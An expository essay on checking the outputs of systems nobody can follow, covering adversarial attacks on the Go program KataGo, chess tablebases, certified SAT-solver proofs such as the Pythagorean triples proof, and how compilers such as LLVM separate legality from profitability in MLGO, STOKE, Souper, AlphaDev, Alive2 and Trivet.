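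This adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 visits per move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. With 10 million visits per move, which took over an hour on good consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, which violates the assumption behind ratings that a player who beats strong opponents will also beat weak ones.

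Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose. The weakness is simple enough to teach, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of the professionals and enthusiasts who had used KataGo since 2019 had exploited it.

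### Attempts at a defence

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new adversaries against the improved KataGo and against two defences of their own. One was nine rounds of alternating training, in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo learned to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might cause the weakness, because the network could have learned to judge whether a group is alive by a local method that fails on large groups.

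| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

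Every defence failed against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. In the "gift" attack, which was a new kind, KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and then could not recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. More search helps but does not solve the problem. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27 percent of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

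A commenter on the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* asked whether KataGo almost has the right concept, with one or two bugs, or whether there will always be another exploit. The results support the second, more worrying possibility, at least for the methods tried so far. In the nine-round experiment, each defender learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 percent of games, given enough search, and then lost to a variation of the attack that a human would find no harder to handle. Tseng and colleagues conclude that it is easy to defend against any fixed attack, but they leave open whether training against a large enough collection of attacks would also protect against new ones.

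Later work has not settled the matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, presented by Ju, Wu and colleagues in 2025, tested a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers. In 720 games that began with a ring already on the board, the original adversary beat a purely convolutional network 70 percent of the time and the mixed one 24 percent. But nobody trained an adversary against the mixed network, and a fixed attack is easier to withstand than one trained against its target. In 2026 the KataGo project released transformer networks, and AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says they misread complicated fights less often. That claim concerns ordinary play, in which KataGo was already far stronger than people when Pelrine beat it.

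### Games with exact answers

For parts of some games, an outsider doesn't have to rely on a program's track record. In Go's life-and-death problems, one side must save a group of stones or kill it, and a program can search some of these problems to the end. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) describes one in which Black must sacrifice stones and then capture the stones that took them. The faster of two solvers needed 46,557 positions to prove that Black lives. A network's evaluations of positions from the same problem were wrong, including one of 0.99 in White's favour on a scale from -1 to 1. The paper suggests that such sacrifices may be too rare in the training games.

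The full board has roughly 10¹⁷² possible positions, too many for exact methods. Even for the 9 by 9 board, KataGo's published opening books contain estimates. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines considered drawn stayed that way after much more search, while the evaluations of some other variations changed a lot.

*Endgame tablebases* give exact answers for chess endings with few pieces. Ken Thompson's table for queen against rook was an early example. A program builds a table by working backwards. It marks every checkmate, then every position from which one side can force a marked one, repeating this until no more positions qualify. The rest are draws. An outsider can test the finished table without trusting the program that built it. If an entry gives White a win in five moves, White must have a move after which every black reply allows a win in four or fewer,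 with at least one reply lasting the full four. If every entry is consistent in this way with the entries one move away, the whole table is right. Tables now cover every ending with up to seven pieces, counting the kings.

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues announced that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly from the opening position. They had combined a search forward from the start with tables covering every position with ten or fewer pieces. This settles the result for anyone who accepts the computation, but it does not give players a rule for reaching the draw.

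Chess players have looked for rules in the tablebases for decades, with limited success. For more than a century, books taught that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops by reaching a defensive set-up that Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published in 1851. In 1983 Thompson's table showed that the bishops usually win, which can take up to 66 moves, but it contained no new rule to replace the old one. In 1991 Lewis Stiller computed an ending with a rook and knight against two knights in which the stronger side needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture or mate. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through the moves, which he knew to be perfect, and judged that a grandmaster would handle such an ending no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

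## How SAT solvers certify answers that nobody can follow

SAT solvers work on problems with too many possibilities to list, yet outsiders can check their answers with a short, simple program. Chess tablebases, by contrast, give exact answers only because the endings they cover have few enough positions to list in full. SAT solvers are the clearest counterexample to the premise that stronger systems produce nothing an outsider can check.

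The formula in a SAT problem consists of *clauses*, such as x ∨ ¬y, which means "x is true or y is false". The parts of a clause, here x and ¬y, are its *literals*, and the clause holds if at least one is true. A solution must make every clause hold.

Chip designers can write a formula that has a solution only if some input makes a circuit misbehave, so they often want the answer "no solution", which means that the circuit is safe. A bug in the solver could therefore produce a false claim that hardware or software is correct, as Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) point out in *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*. *Industrial-Strength Certified SAT Solving through Verified SAT Proof Checking*, by Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva, notes that solvers "can (and sometimes do) have bugs".

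### From counting rules to VSIDS

The basic search method dates from the early 1960s. The solver guesses a value for one variable and works out what follows by *unit propagation*. If all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the last one has to be true, and this may force values in other clauses. If propagation makes every literal in some clause false, the solver goes back and tries the opposite guess.

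A branching rule picks the variable to guess next, and early rules did this by counting. Under the Jeroslow-Wang rule, a literal scores 1/4 for each two-literal clause that contains it, 1/8 for each three-literal clause, and so on. A literal in one two-literal clause and two three-literal clauses scores 1/2, more than the 3/8 for a literal in three three-literal clauses. Another rule, MOMS ("maximum occurrences in clauses of minimum size"), counts occurrences in only the shortest clauses. Short clauses have the fewest ways to be true, so a guess about one of them soon forces other values or exposes a contradiction.

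Anyone with the formula can repeat these counts but still be wrong about why a rule based on them works. Later experiments refuted the rationale given for the Jeroslow-Wang rule, and a different explanation of its success led to better rules.

In the 1990s João Marques-Silva and Karem Sakallah changed how solvers search by introducing *clause learning*. When a solver reaches a contradiction, it traces which guesses caused it. If the solver guessed that a, b and c are all true, but b and c alone caused the contradiction, it adds the clause ¬b ∨ ¬c to the formula. This rules out b and c both being true, whatever the value of a. In *The Impact of Branching Heuristics in Propositional Satisfiability Algorithms*, Marques-Silva found evidence that such pruning may matter more on practical problems than the branching rule does.

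Learned clauses also gave branching rules something new to count. In 2001 Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues, in *Chaff*, presented a solver that was 10 to 100 times faster than its rivals on difficult problems. Its branching rule, VSIDS (for "variable state independent decaying sum"), keeps a score for each variable, starting at zero. Samar, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *An Exponential Separation between Deterministic CDCL and DPLL Solvers*, write the update after conflict number t as

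q(x, t) = b(x, t) + δ × q(x, t - 1).

Here q is the score of variable x, b is 1 if x appears in the clause the solver has just learned and 0 otherwise, and δ is a decay factor between 0 and 1. The solver guesses a value for the unassigned variable with the highest score.

Suppose variable A appeared only in the latest learned clause, and B only in the three clauses before it. With δ at 0.95, a common setting, A scores 1 and B scores 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.86 = 2.71, so the solver picks B. With δ at 0.5, B scores 0.875, so the solver picks A.

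The VSIDS rule fits on one line, but it refers to the solver's recent difficulties, not to anything in the circuit or puzzle that the formula describes. Fourteen years after Chaff, Liang, Ganesh and colleagues (2015) still called it an "enigma" in *Understanding VSIDS Branching Heuristics in Conflict-Driven Clause-Learning SAT Solvers*. They drew each formula as a network, linking variables that share a clause. Such networks often fall into clusters, with many links inside each cluster and few between them. In formulas from practical applications, 61 percent of the variables had a link to another cluster, but these variables received 80 percent of the solver's guesses, even though VSIDS doesn't refer to clusters. Liang and colleagues suggest that settling the linking variables may break a problem into parts that the solver can handle separately.

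They also found that VSIDS ranks variables much like a standard measure of importance in a network, with a correlation of 0.82 for Chaff's version. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure adds up the clauses a variable appears in and discounts older ones by the same decay factor as VSIDS, so the two rankings are bound to be similar.

A better test of an explanation is whether it leads to an improvement. Liang and colleagues argue that the decay works like a moving average, favouring variables that appear in conflicts repeatedly over those that appear once. They borrowed a refinement of moving averages from financial analysis and let the decay vary with the quality of the learned clauses. The solver then solved 351 competition problems instead of 343, a small gain.

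Samar and colleagues proved a stronger result, but only for one family of formulas. On these formulas, a solver with clause learning and VSIDS finishes in time that grows as a fixed power of the formula's size, while every solver of the older type needs exponential time. Their proof requires δ to be at most 0.5, so that variables in the newest clause always come first, as A did. It also assumes that the solver restarts after every conflict and never discards a learned clause. Twenty-five years after Chaff, researchers can fully explain the success of VSIDS only on special formulas and with unusual settings.

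### Why "no solution" needs a proof

If the solver reports a solution, an auditor doesn't need to know how the solver found it. The solution serves as the certificate, because the auditor can put its values into the formula and confirm that every clause contains a true literal. This check takes time proportional to the formula's length.

When a solver answers "no solution", the auditor has no assignment to substitute into the formula and check. Even a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments, far too many to try. Some unsolvable formulas probably have no short certificate either, according to *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016).

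Checking each answer a solver gives is easier than proving the solver itself correct. The solver writes down the clauses it learns, and a separate program tests them one by one. Researchers have built solvers that are proven correct, but Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp report that these solvers were much slower than the best ordinary ones, whose speed depends on low-level code that is extremely hard to verify.

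A formula with four clauses on two variables shows how this works. Each of the first four lines below is a clause that rules out one of the four possible assignments, so the formula has no solution. The last two lines are the solver's proof.

| Number | Clause | How the checker confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x ∨ y | Given |
| 2 | x ∨ ¬y | Given |
| 3 | ¬x ∨ y | Given |
| 4 | ¬x ∨ ¬y | Given |
| 5 | x | Suppose x is false. Clause 1 forces y to be true, and then both literals in clause 2 are false. |
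| 6 | (empty) | Clause 5 makes x true. Clause 3 forces y to be true, and then both literals in clause 4 are false. |

To test a learned clause, the checker assumes that all its literals are false and applies unit propagation. If this leads to a contradiction, the clause must hold in every solution, so the checker adds it to the formula for use in later steps. The empty clause has no literals, so no assignment can make it true. Confirming it proves that the formula has no solution.

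Without clause 4, the formula has a solution, with x and y both true. A faulty solver might still report that there is none and output the same two lines as its proof. The checker accepts clause 5, because it depends only on clauses 1 and 2. At the last line, it derives that x and y are true, finds no contradiction and rejects the proof.

The check does not depend on how the solver found clause 5, whether through VSIDS, a neural network, or a coin toss. Designers can therefore make the search as opaque as they like without weakening the grounds for accepting the answer.

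### DRAT, LRAT and verified checkers

Real solvers also add clauses that do not follow from the formula. For example, if a formula's only clause is x ∨ y, x need not be true, because y could be true instead. But no clause contains ¬x, so setting x to true cannot make any clause false. A solver can therefore add the clause x, which rules out some solutions but leaves at least one.

*DRAT*, the most widely used proof format, allows a general version of this step. A solver may add a clause C if C contains a literal x that passes a test against every clause D containing ¬x. For each D, the checker combines C with the other literals of D and confirms by unit propagation that the formula implies the combined clause. If an existing solution violates C, switching x to true repairs it. The switch could falsify only clauses containing ¬x, and the test guarantees that each of these has another true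 literal. DRAT proofs can also delete clauses, which saves memory and can't make a solvable formula unsolvable.

DRAT proofs are easy for solvers to write but slow to check. The proof lists each new clause without naming the earlier ones that justify it, so the checker has to search the formula for them, and a single step can involve thousands of forced values. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues designed the *LRAT* format to remove this search. In LRAT, the line for clause 5 in the example is "5 1 0 1 2 0". It means that clause 5 contains variable 1, which is x, and that the checker should use clauses 1 and 2 in that order. The zeros mark where each list ends. The last line of the proof, "6 0 5 3 4 0", adds the empty clause as clause 6, using clauses 5, 3 and 4.

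Such hints make checking simple. For an earlier format without the step that switches x, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp printed a complete checker in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked proofs for 280 competition problems in 14 minutes, not counting the time needed to produce the hints, while the standard DRAT checker took more than a day.

A checker this simple is also much easier to verify than a solver. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues wrote two LRAT checkers in different theorem provers, which are programs for writing mathematical proofs that a machine can check. For one checker, they proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the formula has no solution, whatever hints it receives. An unverified program can therefore supply the hints. If that program makes a mistake, the checker may reject a good proof, but it will not accept a false answer.

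Later checkers are verified closer to the level of machine code. *Verified LRAT and LPR Proof Checking with cake_lpr*, by Tan, Heule and Myreen, describes one that also handles a more powerful proof format. Lammich's *Fast and Verified UNSAT Certificate Checking* describes a checker verified down to the low-level code that a compiler turns into machine instructions, with a proof that also covers the format of the input file.

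### A 200-terabyte proof

Whole numbers a, b and c form a Pythagorean triple if a² + b² = c², as 3, 4 and 5 do. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that this is impossible. Such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825.

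The formula has one variable for each number, true for red and false for blue. Each Pythagorean triple adds two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, the clause x₃ ∨ x₄ ∨ x₅ forbids three blues, and ¬x₃ ∨ ¬x₄ ∨ ¬x₅ forbids three reds. A colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 takes about a second to check. To show that no colouring works up to 7,825, the team needed a proof that covers every colouring.

They split the problem into a million cases with a rule that scored how much each guess would simplify the formula. The rule contained three "magic" constants, which they tuned by hand. This cut the estimated work from 300,000 processor hours to 35,000, and 800 processor cores finished the job in about two days. They judged the constants by speed, much as Stockfish's developers judged its weights by games won. Unlike a bad weight in Stockfish, which could lead to a worse move, a bad constant here could only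 make the proof take longer.

The DRAT proof filled almost 200 terabytes. Compression brought it down to 14 terabytes, still too much to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate that records how they divided the cases. Anyone can use it to regenerate the proof in about 13,000 processor hours, then check it in another 16,000.

Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp checked the proof with a formally verified checker. Adding hints increased the proof's size to 389 terabytes. The checker spent 2,608 processor days on the million cases, and confirming that together they covered every possibility took 12 minutes. Their format could not express an initial simplification of the formula, so that step remained unchecked. Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues checked it with LRAT soon afterwards. One of their verified checkers took eight and a half minutes, and the other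 took less than nine seconds.

A machine has confirmed every step, but nobody can follow the proof as an argument. Heule and colleagues write that, for a human, proofs from SAT solvers are "a giant heap of random information". They did find one readable piece. Swapping red and blue everywhere makes no difference, so they fixed the colour of one number. With that colour fixed, 2,304 numbers had the same colour in every solution up to 7,824. Of these, 5,180 and 5,865 are always red, and 625 and 7,800 are always blue. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 can be neither red nor blue.

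Anyone with a calculator can confirm these two triples. But that still leaves the question of why those four numbers must have those colours, and the answer is again a computation. Heule and colleagues left open whether a human-readable proof exists.

### What certificates cost

The 2026 rules of the SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, require every solver in the main track to certify both satisfiable and unsatisfiable answers (*Competition Tracks*). The same requirement applies to AI-generated solvers, which have their own sub-track. A solver that uses a technique without proof support must enter a separate experimental track, where it can win an award only by outperforming leading solvers from the main track.

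This gives designers a reason either to avoid techniques they cannot justify step by step or to work out a justification. Symmetry breaking shows that the effort can be worthwhile. Heule and colleagues called even a simple case, fixing one number's colour in the Pythagorean triples problem, "tricky" to express in DRAT. By 2026, entrants to the SAT Competition could choose between several kinds of proof, and the competition's *Output Format* lists verified checkers for them. The Karlsruhe research group SAtRes reports in *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) that the winner of that year's main track combined a symmetry-breaking tool with the solver Kissat.

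Certificates are harder to produce when many solvers work together. The most powerful parallel systems run many solvers on the same formula and let them share learned clauses, so a step in one solver's reasoning may depend on steps in hundreds of others. A method from 2023 gathers all the necessary steps into a single proof. Götz, Dörr and Schreiber (2026) report in *A Natively Parallel Proof Framework for Clause-Sharing SAT Solving* that on 1,520 cores, assembling this proof took about as long as solving the problem, and checking it took twice as long. The competition's parallel track requires solvers to back up the solutions they find, but not their claims that no solution exists.

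*Trusted Scalable SAT Solving with On-The-Fly LRAT Checking* (Schreiber, 2024) avoids the single proof by checking clauses while the solvers run. Each solver sends the clauses it learns to its own checker. If a clause passes, the checker can attach a signature computed with a secret key that only the checkers have. When another solver receives the clause, that solver's checker recomputes the signature before accepting it, so it is very likely to catch a clause garbled in transmission. On 76 cores, live checking made a typical run 40 percent slower, while producing and checking a single proof made it more than 330 percent slower. *FMCAD'26* (SAtRes, 2026) announces a formally verified version that takes less than 20 percent longer than the unverified one.

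SAtRes entered its parallel solver Mallob in the 2026 competition both with and without live checking. The unchecked version won the parallel track, solving 300 problems, and SAtRes describes the checked version as "significantly weaker". Checking may account for only part of the gap, because the checked version also used CaDiCaL instead of Kissat as its underlying solver.

Live checking also leaves no proof behind, so anyone who was not present must either trust that the checkers accepted every step or rerun the whole computation. Götz and colleagues avoid this by having each solver write its own proof file. Checkers then process the files in parallel and compare the clauses that solvers imported from one another with the originals. They tested the method on up to 3,072 cores but have not yet formally verified their checker.

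### What stays outside the check

Even a verified checker has a *trusted base*, meaning everything that must be right for a successful check to mean what people take it to mean. This includes the computer's memory and the small programs that connect one stage of checking to the next. *Scalable Proof Producing Multi-Threaded SAT Solving with Gimsatul* (2022) describes a weak point in a verified checker for proofs split into cases. The checking itself is verified, but the message that a case has no solution is passed as a command-line argument, which anyone could forge.

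The biggest thing a certificate leaves unchecked is the encoding, the translation of the original question into clauses. The certificate proves only that the resulting formula has no solution. Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp state that their result verifies the Pythagorean triples theorem "provided that its encoding as a propositional formula is correct". This condition is easy to accept here because a programmer can read all 19 lines of the program that writes the formula.

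Errors in an encoding are much easier to catch when the answer is a solution than when it is a proof that no solution exists. If the program had left out the triple 3, 4, 5 and the solver had returned a colouring in which all three were red, anyone who tested the colouring against the original question would notice. If the program had wrongly included 3, 4, 6 as a triple, the extra clauses might make the formula unsolvable even though a proper colouring exists, and the checker would still accept every line of the proof.

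Harder problems need cleverer encodings, which are more difficult to check by reading. *Happy Ending* (Heule and Scheucher, 2024) proved that any 30 points in a plane, with no three on a line, include six that form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The formula contains no coordinates. For every three points, ordered from left to right, a variable records whether the third lies above or below the line through the first two. Heule and Scheucher estimated that a straightforward version would take about 1,000 processor years. A more compact encoding and a better way of splitting the work reduced this to about 2.

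Heule and Scheucher used certificates to check both the search and the changes between the two encodings. The search produced 180 terabytes of proof, which a verified checker tested as it arrived. They call the straightforward encoding the "trusted encoding" because they provide no machine-checked proof that it is correct. To accept the theorem on the basis of their paper, a reader has to follow the geometry and agree that the clauses in this encoding describe points in a plane.

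## How compilers keep correctness apart from judgement

A SAT certificate lets an auditor accept an answer without knowing how the solver searched for it. Compilers also separate correctness from judgement, although they rarely produce a certificate. Each change a compiler makes while translating a program into machine instructions must preserve the program's meaning and should make it faster or smaller. Compiler engineers call the first requirement *legality* and the second *profitability*. A mistake about legality can make a program compute wrong results, while a mistake about profitability only wastes time or space.

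LLVM, the open-source compiler framework behind the C and C++ compiler Clang, does much of its rewriting in an intermediate language that sits between source code and machine code. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Generalizing Peephole Optimizations*, write rewrite rules in the form "condition ⊨ old code ⇒ new code", for example

PowerOfTwo(C) ⊨ x × C ⇒ x ≪ log₂(C).

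A compiler may replace multiplication by C with a left shift of the binary digits if C is a power of two, so x × 8 becomes x shifted left by three places. This condition is enough to make the replacement legal. The replacement is considered profitable for a separate reason, that processors usually shift faster than they multiply.

It is tempting to add the reverse rule and replace division by 2 with a shift one place to the right. For signed numbers, which can be negative, this rule is wrong:

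| x | x divided by 2 | x shifted right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 3 |
| -6 | -3 | -3 |
| -7 | -3 | -4 |
| -1 | 0 | -1 |

Replacing x / 2 with a right shift by one bit can change the result in C, because division rounds towards zero and the shift rounds down. In 8 bits, -1 is 11111111. The shift drops the last digit and repeats the first, which gives -1 again, while division gives 0. The results differ for every odd negative number, or 64 of the 256 possible 8-bit values. The replacement is correct if the compiler can prove that x is not negative, or if it first adds 1 to negative numbers, which turns -1 into 0 and -7 into -6. The addition takes extra instructions, so the compiler then has to estimate whether the replacement is still worthwhile.

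Compilers used handcrafted heuristics mostly to decide whether an optimisation was worthwhile. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Coding Agents Implement Missed Compiler Optimizations?* that a new optimisation must be both correct and profitable to enter LLVM, and that reviewers may reject a correct one if it complicates the compiler without making programs meaningfully faster.

### A neural network decides what to inline

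*Function inlining* replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. Suppose scale(x, k) multiplies x by k, and a program calls scale(x, 1). After inlining the call, the compiler can remove the multiplication, since multiplying by 1 does nothing. If no other calls remain, it can delete the function too. But inlining a function with fifty callers may create fifty copies of its body. Fot and Vinarsky (2026), in *Portable models as a replacement for industrial heuristics in compiler optimizations*, list possible drawbacks, including larger code, more demand for the processor's fast memory and longer compilation.

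LLVM's handcrafted inliner estimates the cost of a function's body after it is copied into the caller and simplified, then compares this with a threshold. The threshold depends on factors such as how often the call runs and whether the programmer marked the function for inlining. On request, Clang reports each inlined call with its cost and threshold. This gives a readable reason that the compiler acted on, but it does not establish that inlining helped. Fot and Vinarsky trained a model to copy the decisions that compilers had made at 336,938 calls, and they caution that agreement with a compiler does not directly prove that a program is faster.

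*MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a small neural network to decide whether to inline a call when the goal is a smaller program. The network receives 11 numbers about the call, including the size of both functions, how many places call each of them, how many arguments are constants, and a cost estimate. As with Stockfish's later networks, people still chose the inputs but no longer set how much each one counts.

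Nobody knew the right answer for any particular call, so the team could not train the network on solved examples. They first trained it to imitate the old heuristic, then let it improve by trial and error on more than 28,000 pieces of a Google search application. In simplified form, their main method changes the network's weights θ after each trial compilation by

θ ← θ + α × (R - B) × Σ ∇ log π(a | s).

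R is the space saved in this trial, B is the space the old heuristic saves, π(a | s) is the probability the network gave to decision a in situation s, and α sets the size of the step. The sum runs over all the decisions in the trial. If the code comes out smaller than under the old heuristic, every decision in that trial becomes more likely, including any bad ones. LLVM produces machine code only after inlining, which made the saving from a single decision hard to measure, so even during training the team had to give all the decisions the same credit instead of judging each one.

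After about 12 hours of training, the network cut the size of the search application's code by 4.95 percent compared with LLVM's strongest setting for small programs. A second method added random noise to the network's weights and moved them in the directions that produced smaller code. It cut the size by 3.74 percent, or by 5.94 percent with a deeper network and about 150 hours of training. The networks also shrank programs they had not seen in training, and still saved space, though somewhat less, on versions of the software and of LLVM from four months later.

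A bad decision by the network cannot make the program wrong, because the network only recommends whether to copy a function's body into the code that calls it. Trofin and colleagues write, "we replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". The code that does the copying is unchanged, and the compiler handles correctness and programmers' explicit instructions without consulting the network. Bad decisions might still enlarge a correct program until later stages of compilation became very slow, so the team capped its growth. They also ruled out training during normal use, so that the same source code always produces the same output. Google was still using a neural inliner years later. Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Magellan* that it shrank a set of more than ten production programs by 8.52 percent on average.

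### Search that writes the code

A *superoptimiser* relies less on the compiler's existing code. It searches for a new sequence of instructions meant to do the same job as the original more efficiently, so the search itself can produce an incorrect program.

Henry Massalin's original superoptimiser of 1987 tried ever longer sequences of instructions and kept the first that agreed with the original program on a set of tests. According to Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, it could handle up to 12 instructions, but only by choosing from a menu of 10 to 15 kinds. Their own program, STOKE, gave up on trying everything. It makes random changes to a program and scores each result with the sum

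cost = correctness term + performance term.

The correctness term counts wrong output bits on test inputs. If the right output is 0110 and a candidate returns 0111, the penalty is 1. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the total and sometimes accepts one that raises it, which helps it avoid getting stuck. It may go through many incorrect programs before it reaches a good one. A formal validator could handle fewer than 100 candidates per second, far too few to guide such a search, so STOKE uses it only on the most promising results. For a multiplication routine in the cryptographic library OpenSSL, STOKE found code that ran 1.6 times as fast as the fully optimised output of the compiler GCC. The code used one hardware multiplication instead of GCC's four, and the validator confirmed that it was equivalent to the original.

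*Souper* (Sasnauskas, Ketema and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to LLVM's intermediate language. It uses an SMT solver, a relative of the SAT solver that also handles arithmetic, to check whether any input makes the old and new code give different results. If none exists, the change is legal. If the change replaced division by 2 with a right shift, the solver could return -1 as an input for which the results differ. One piece of code may have several hundred candidate replacements, and *PrediPrune* (2025) uses machine learning to discard some of them before this slow check. A wrong prediction can discard a good replacement but can't let a bad one through, because the solver still checks the remaining candidates.

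When Sasnauskas and colleagues used Souper to build LLVM itself, it found about 7,900 different optimisations and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting copy of Clang was 4.4 percent smaller but about 2 percent slower. In that test Souper had only replaced variables with constants, which should never slow a program down. A solver had confirmed that each change was legal, but the researchers could not explain the slowdown, writing, "We do not yet know why".

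DeepMind's AlphaDev applied AlphaZero's methods to the same kind of problem. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which each move adds one machine instruction, and AlphaDev wins by building a correct and fast routine. For sorting three numbers, it found a routine of 17 instructions, while the best human one had 18. A search through roughly 10³² programs, using shortcuts, then showed that no shorter routine exists. For five numbers, AlphaDev's routine had 42 instructions instead of 46.

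The researchers tested the correctness of AlphaDev's sorting routines on example inputs, which is better evidence for sorting than for most tasks. A routine that only compares and moves numbers depends on their order, not their size. Thirteen inputs therefore cover every case for three numbers: six orders without ties and seven with. AlphaDev also produced a routine for reading compactly stored numbers that ran about three times as fast as the human version. The search tested that routine on 80 inputs that covered common uses, which shows that it worked on those inputs but doesn't prove that it works on all others.

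AlphaDev produced no justification for removing an instruction, but people found one. The usual routine computes min(A, B, C) after an earlier step has ensured that B is no larger than C, so min(A, B) gives the same result. The researchers translated the routines into C++, and LLVM's developers accepted them into its standard library. The new routines sorted sequences of five elements up to 70 percent faster, and sequences of more than 250,000 about 1.7 percent faster. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (2023) then presented a plain C++ routine for sorting three numbers that was faster than AlphaDev's. With overhead subtracted, AlphaDev's routine took 6 percent longer in one test with Clang and 24 percent longer in one with GCC. Newer versions of both compilers turn the plain C++ routine into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, so the shortest routine is not necessarily the fastest.

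### Translation validation

Proving an entire compiler correct is a huge task. *Translation validation* instead checks a single change by comparing the code before and after it. It produces either a proof that the change is legal or an input on which the change breaks the code. The leading tool for LLVM is Alive2, which uses an SMT solver much as Souper does. LLVM's developers use Alive2 to check new optimisations before accepting them.

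Alive2 requires the new code to *refine* the old, rather than behave identically on every input, because languages such as C leave some operations undefined. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) defines refinement case by case, using the term *poison*, LLVM's marker for an ill-defined result. For example, an addition produces poison if it overflows when the programmer promised it would not.

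| What the old code does on an input | What the new code may do |
|---|---|
| Something undefined at once, such as dividing by zero | Anything |
| Returns poison | Return any value or poison, but do nothing undefined at once |
| Returns an ordinary value | Return the same value, and do nothing undefined |

Suppose a compiler replaces the test x + 1 > x with "true". In 8 bits, 127 + 1 wraps around to -128, so the test should be false for 127. But C leaves signed overflow undefined, and LLVM can mark the addition as never overflowing. The original code then returns poison for 127, which makes the replacement legal, even if a programmer wrote the test to detect overflow. The faulty division rule can become legal in the same way. LLVM has an "exact" flag that makes any division with a remainder undefined, so -1 is no longer a counterexample to replacing the division with a shift.

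A successful check generally means that the change follows the language's rules, which may not match what the programmer intended. The check also covers only results, not running time, so a program can pass and still miss its deadline.

### Where the checks stop

Alive2 cannot check everything. It works on numbers of a fixed width, so a proof for 32 bits does not cover 64 bits. It unrolls loops a fixed number of times and does not check later iterations. It can also run out of time on arithmetic that looks easy. For example, (x / y) × y ≤ x always holds for unsigned numbers because the division rounds down, but Alive2 had not confirmed this for 32 bits after two hours.

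Trivet, the tool Liao and colleagues present in their paper on validation, settled the same case in under six minutes. A language model tries to prove that a change is legal and, in parallel, looks for an input that shows it is not. The theorem prover Lean then checks whatever the model produces. Trivet rejects proofs with gaps and does not let the model alter the claim. It proved all 74 legal changes in a test set and refuted 73 of the 74 illegal ones.

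One of the changes involves a loop that starts from n / a and counts how often it can subtract b. The new code simply computes n / (a × b). The model has to supply a statement that stays true in every round, such as

q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a × b)⌋,

where q is the number of subtractions so far and x is what remains. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one, so the total never changes. When the loop stops, x is smaller than b and q is the answer. This covers any number of rounds, which unrolling cannot do. Trivet is slow on easy cases, typically taking about eight minutes where Alive2 needs less than a second, and it does not yet cover memory or fractional numbers.

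A larger gap lies between the checked rule and the compiler that people run. LLVM's main collection of small rewrites is more than 50,000 lines of handwritten C++. Developers can prove that an example of a new rule is legal, but the C++ may also apply the rule where it is illegal. Optimisation passes account for a significant share of LLVM's reported bugs. The guarantee in *MLGO* that the network cannot break a program therefore depends on the rest of the compiler being correct. A new inlining policy could expose an old bug by sending later stages code they had never received before.

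Xu and colleagues tested coding agents on this step from example to rule by asking them to implement 19 optimisations that LLVM had been missing. Three of the four models, which newer ones have since overtaken, wrote illegal rewrites for between four and seven tasks each, while the fourth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote none. LLVM's existing tests rarely exposed the errors, so the researchers generated thousands of variations and ran Alive2 on the results. Language models do better when the validator is part of the process. Liao and colleagues generalised optimisations by having a model propose broader rules, Alive2 test them, and a simulator estimate the speed. This succeeded for 90 of 102 optimisations. A maintainer had admitted "I don't know how to generalize this specific fold" about one of these, which LLVM's developers had left unresolved.

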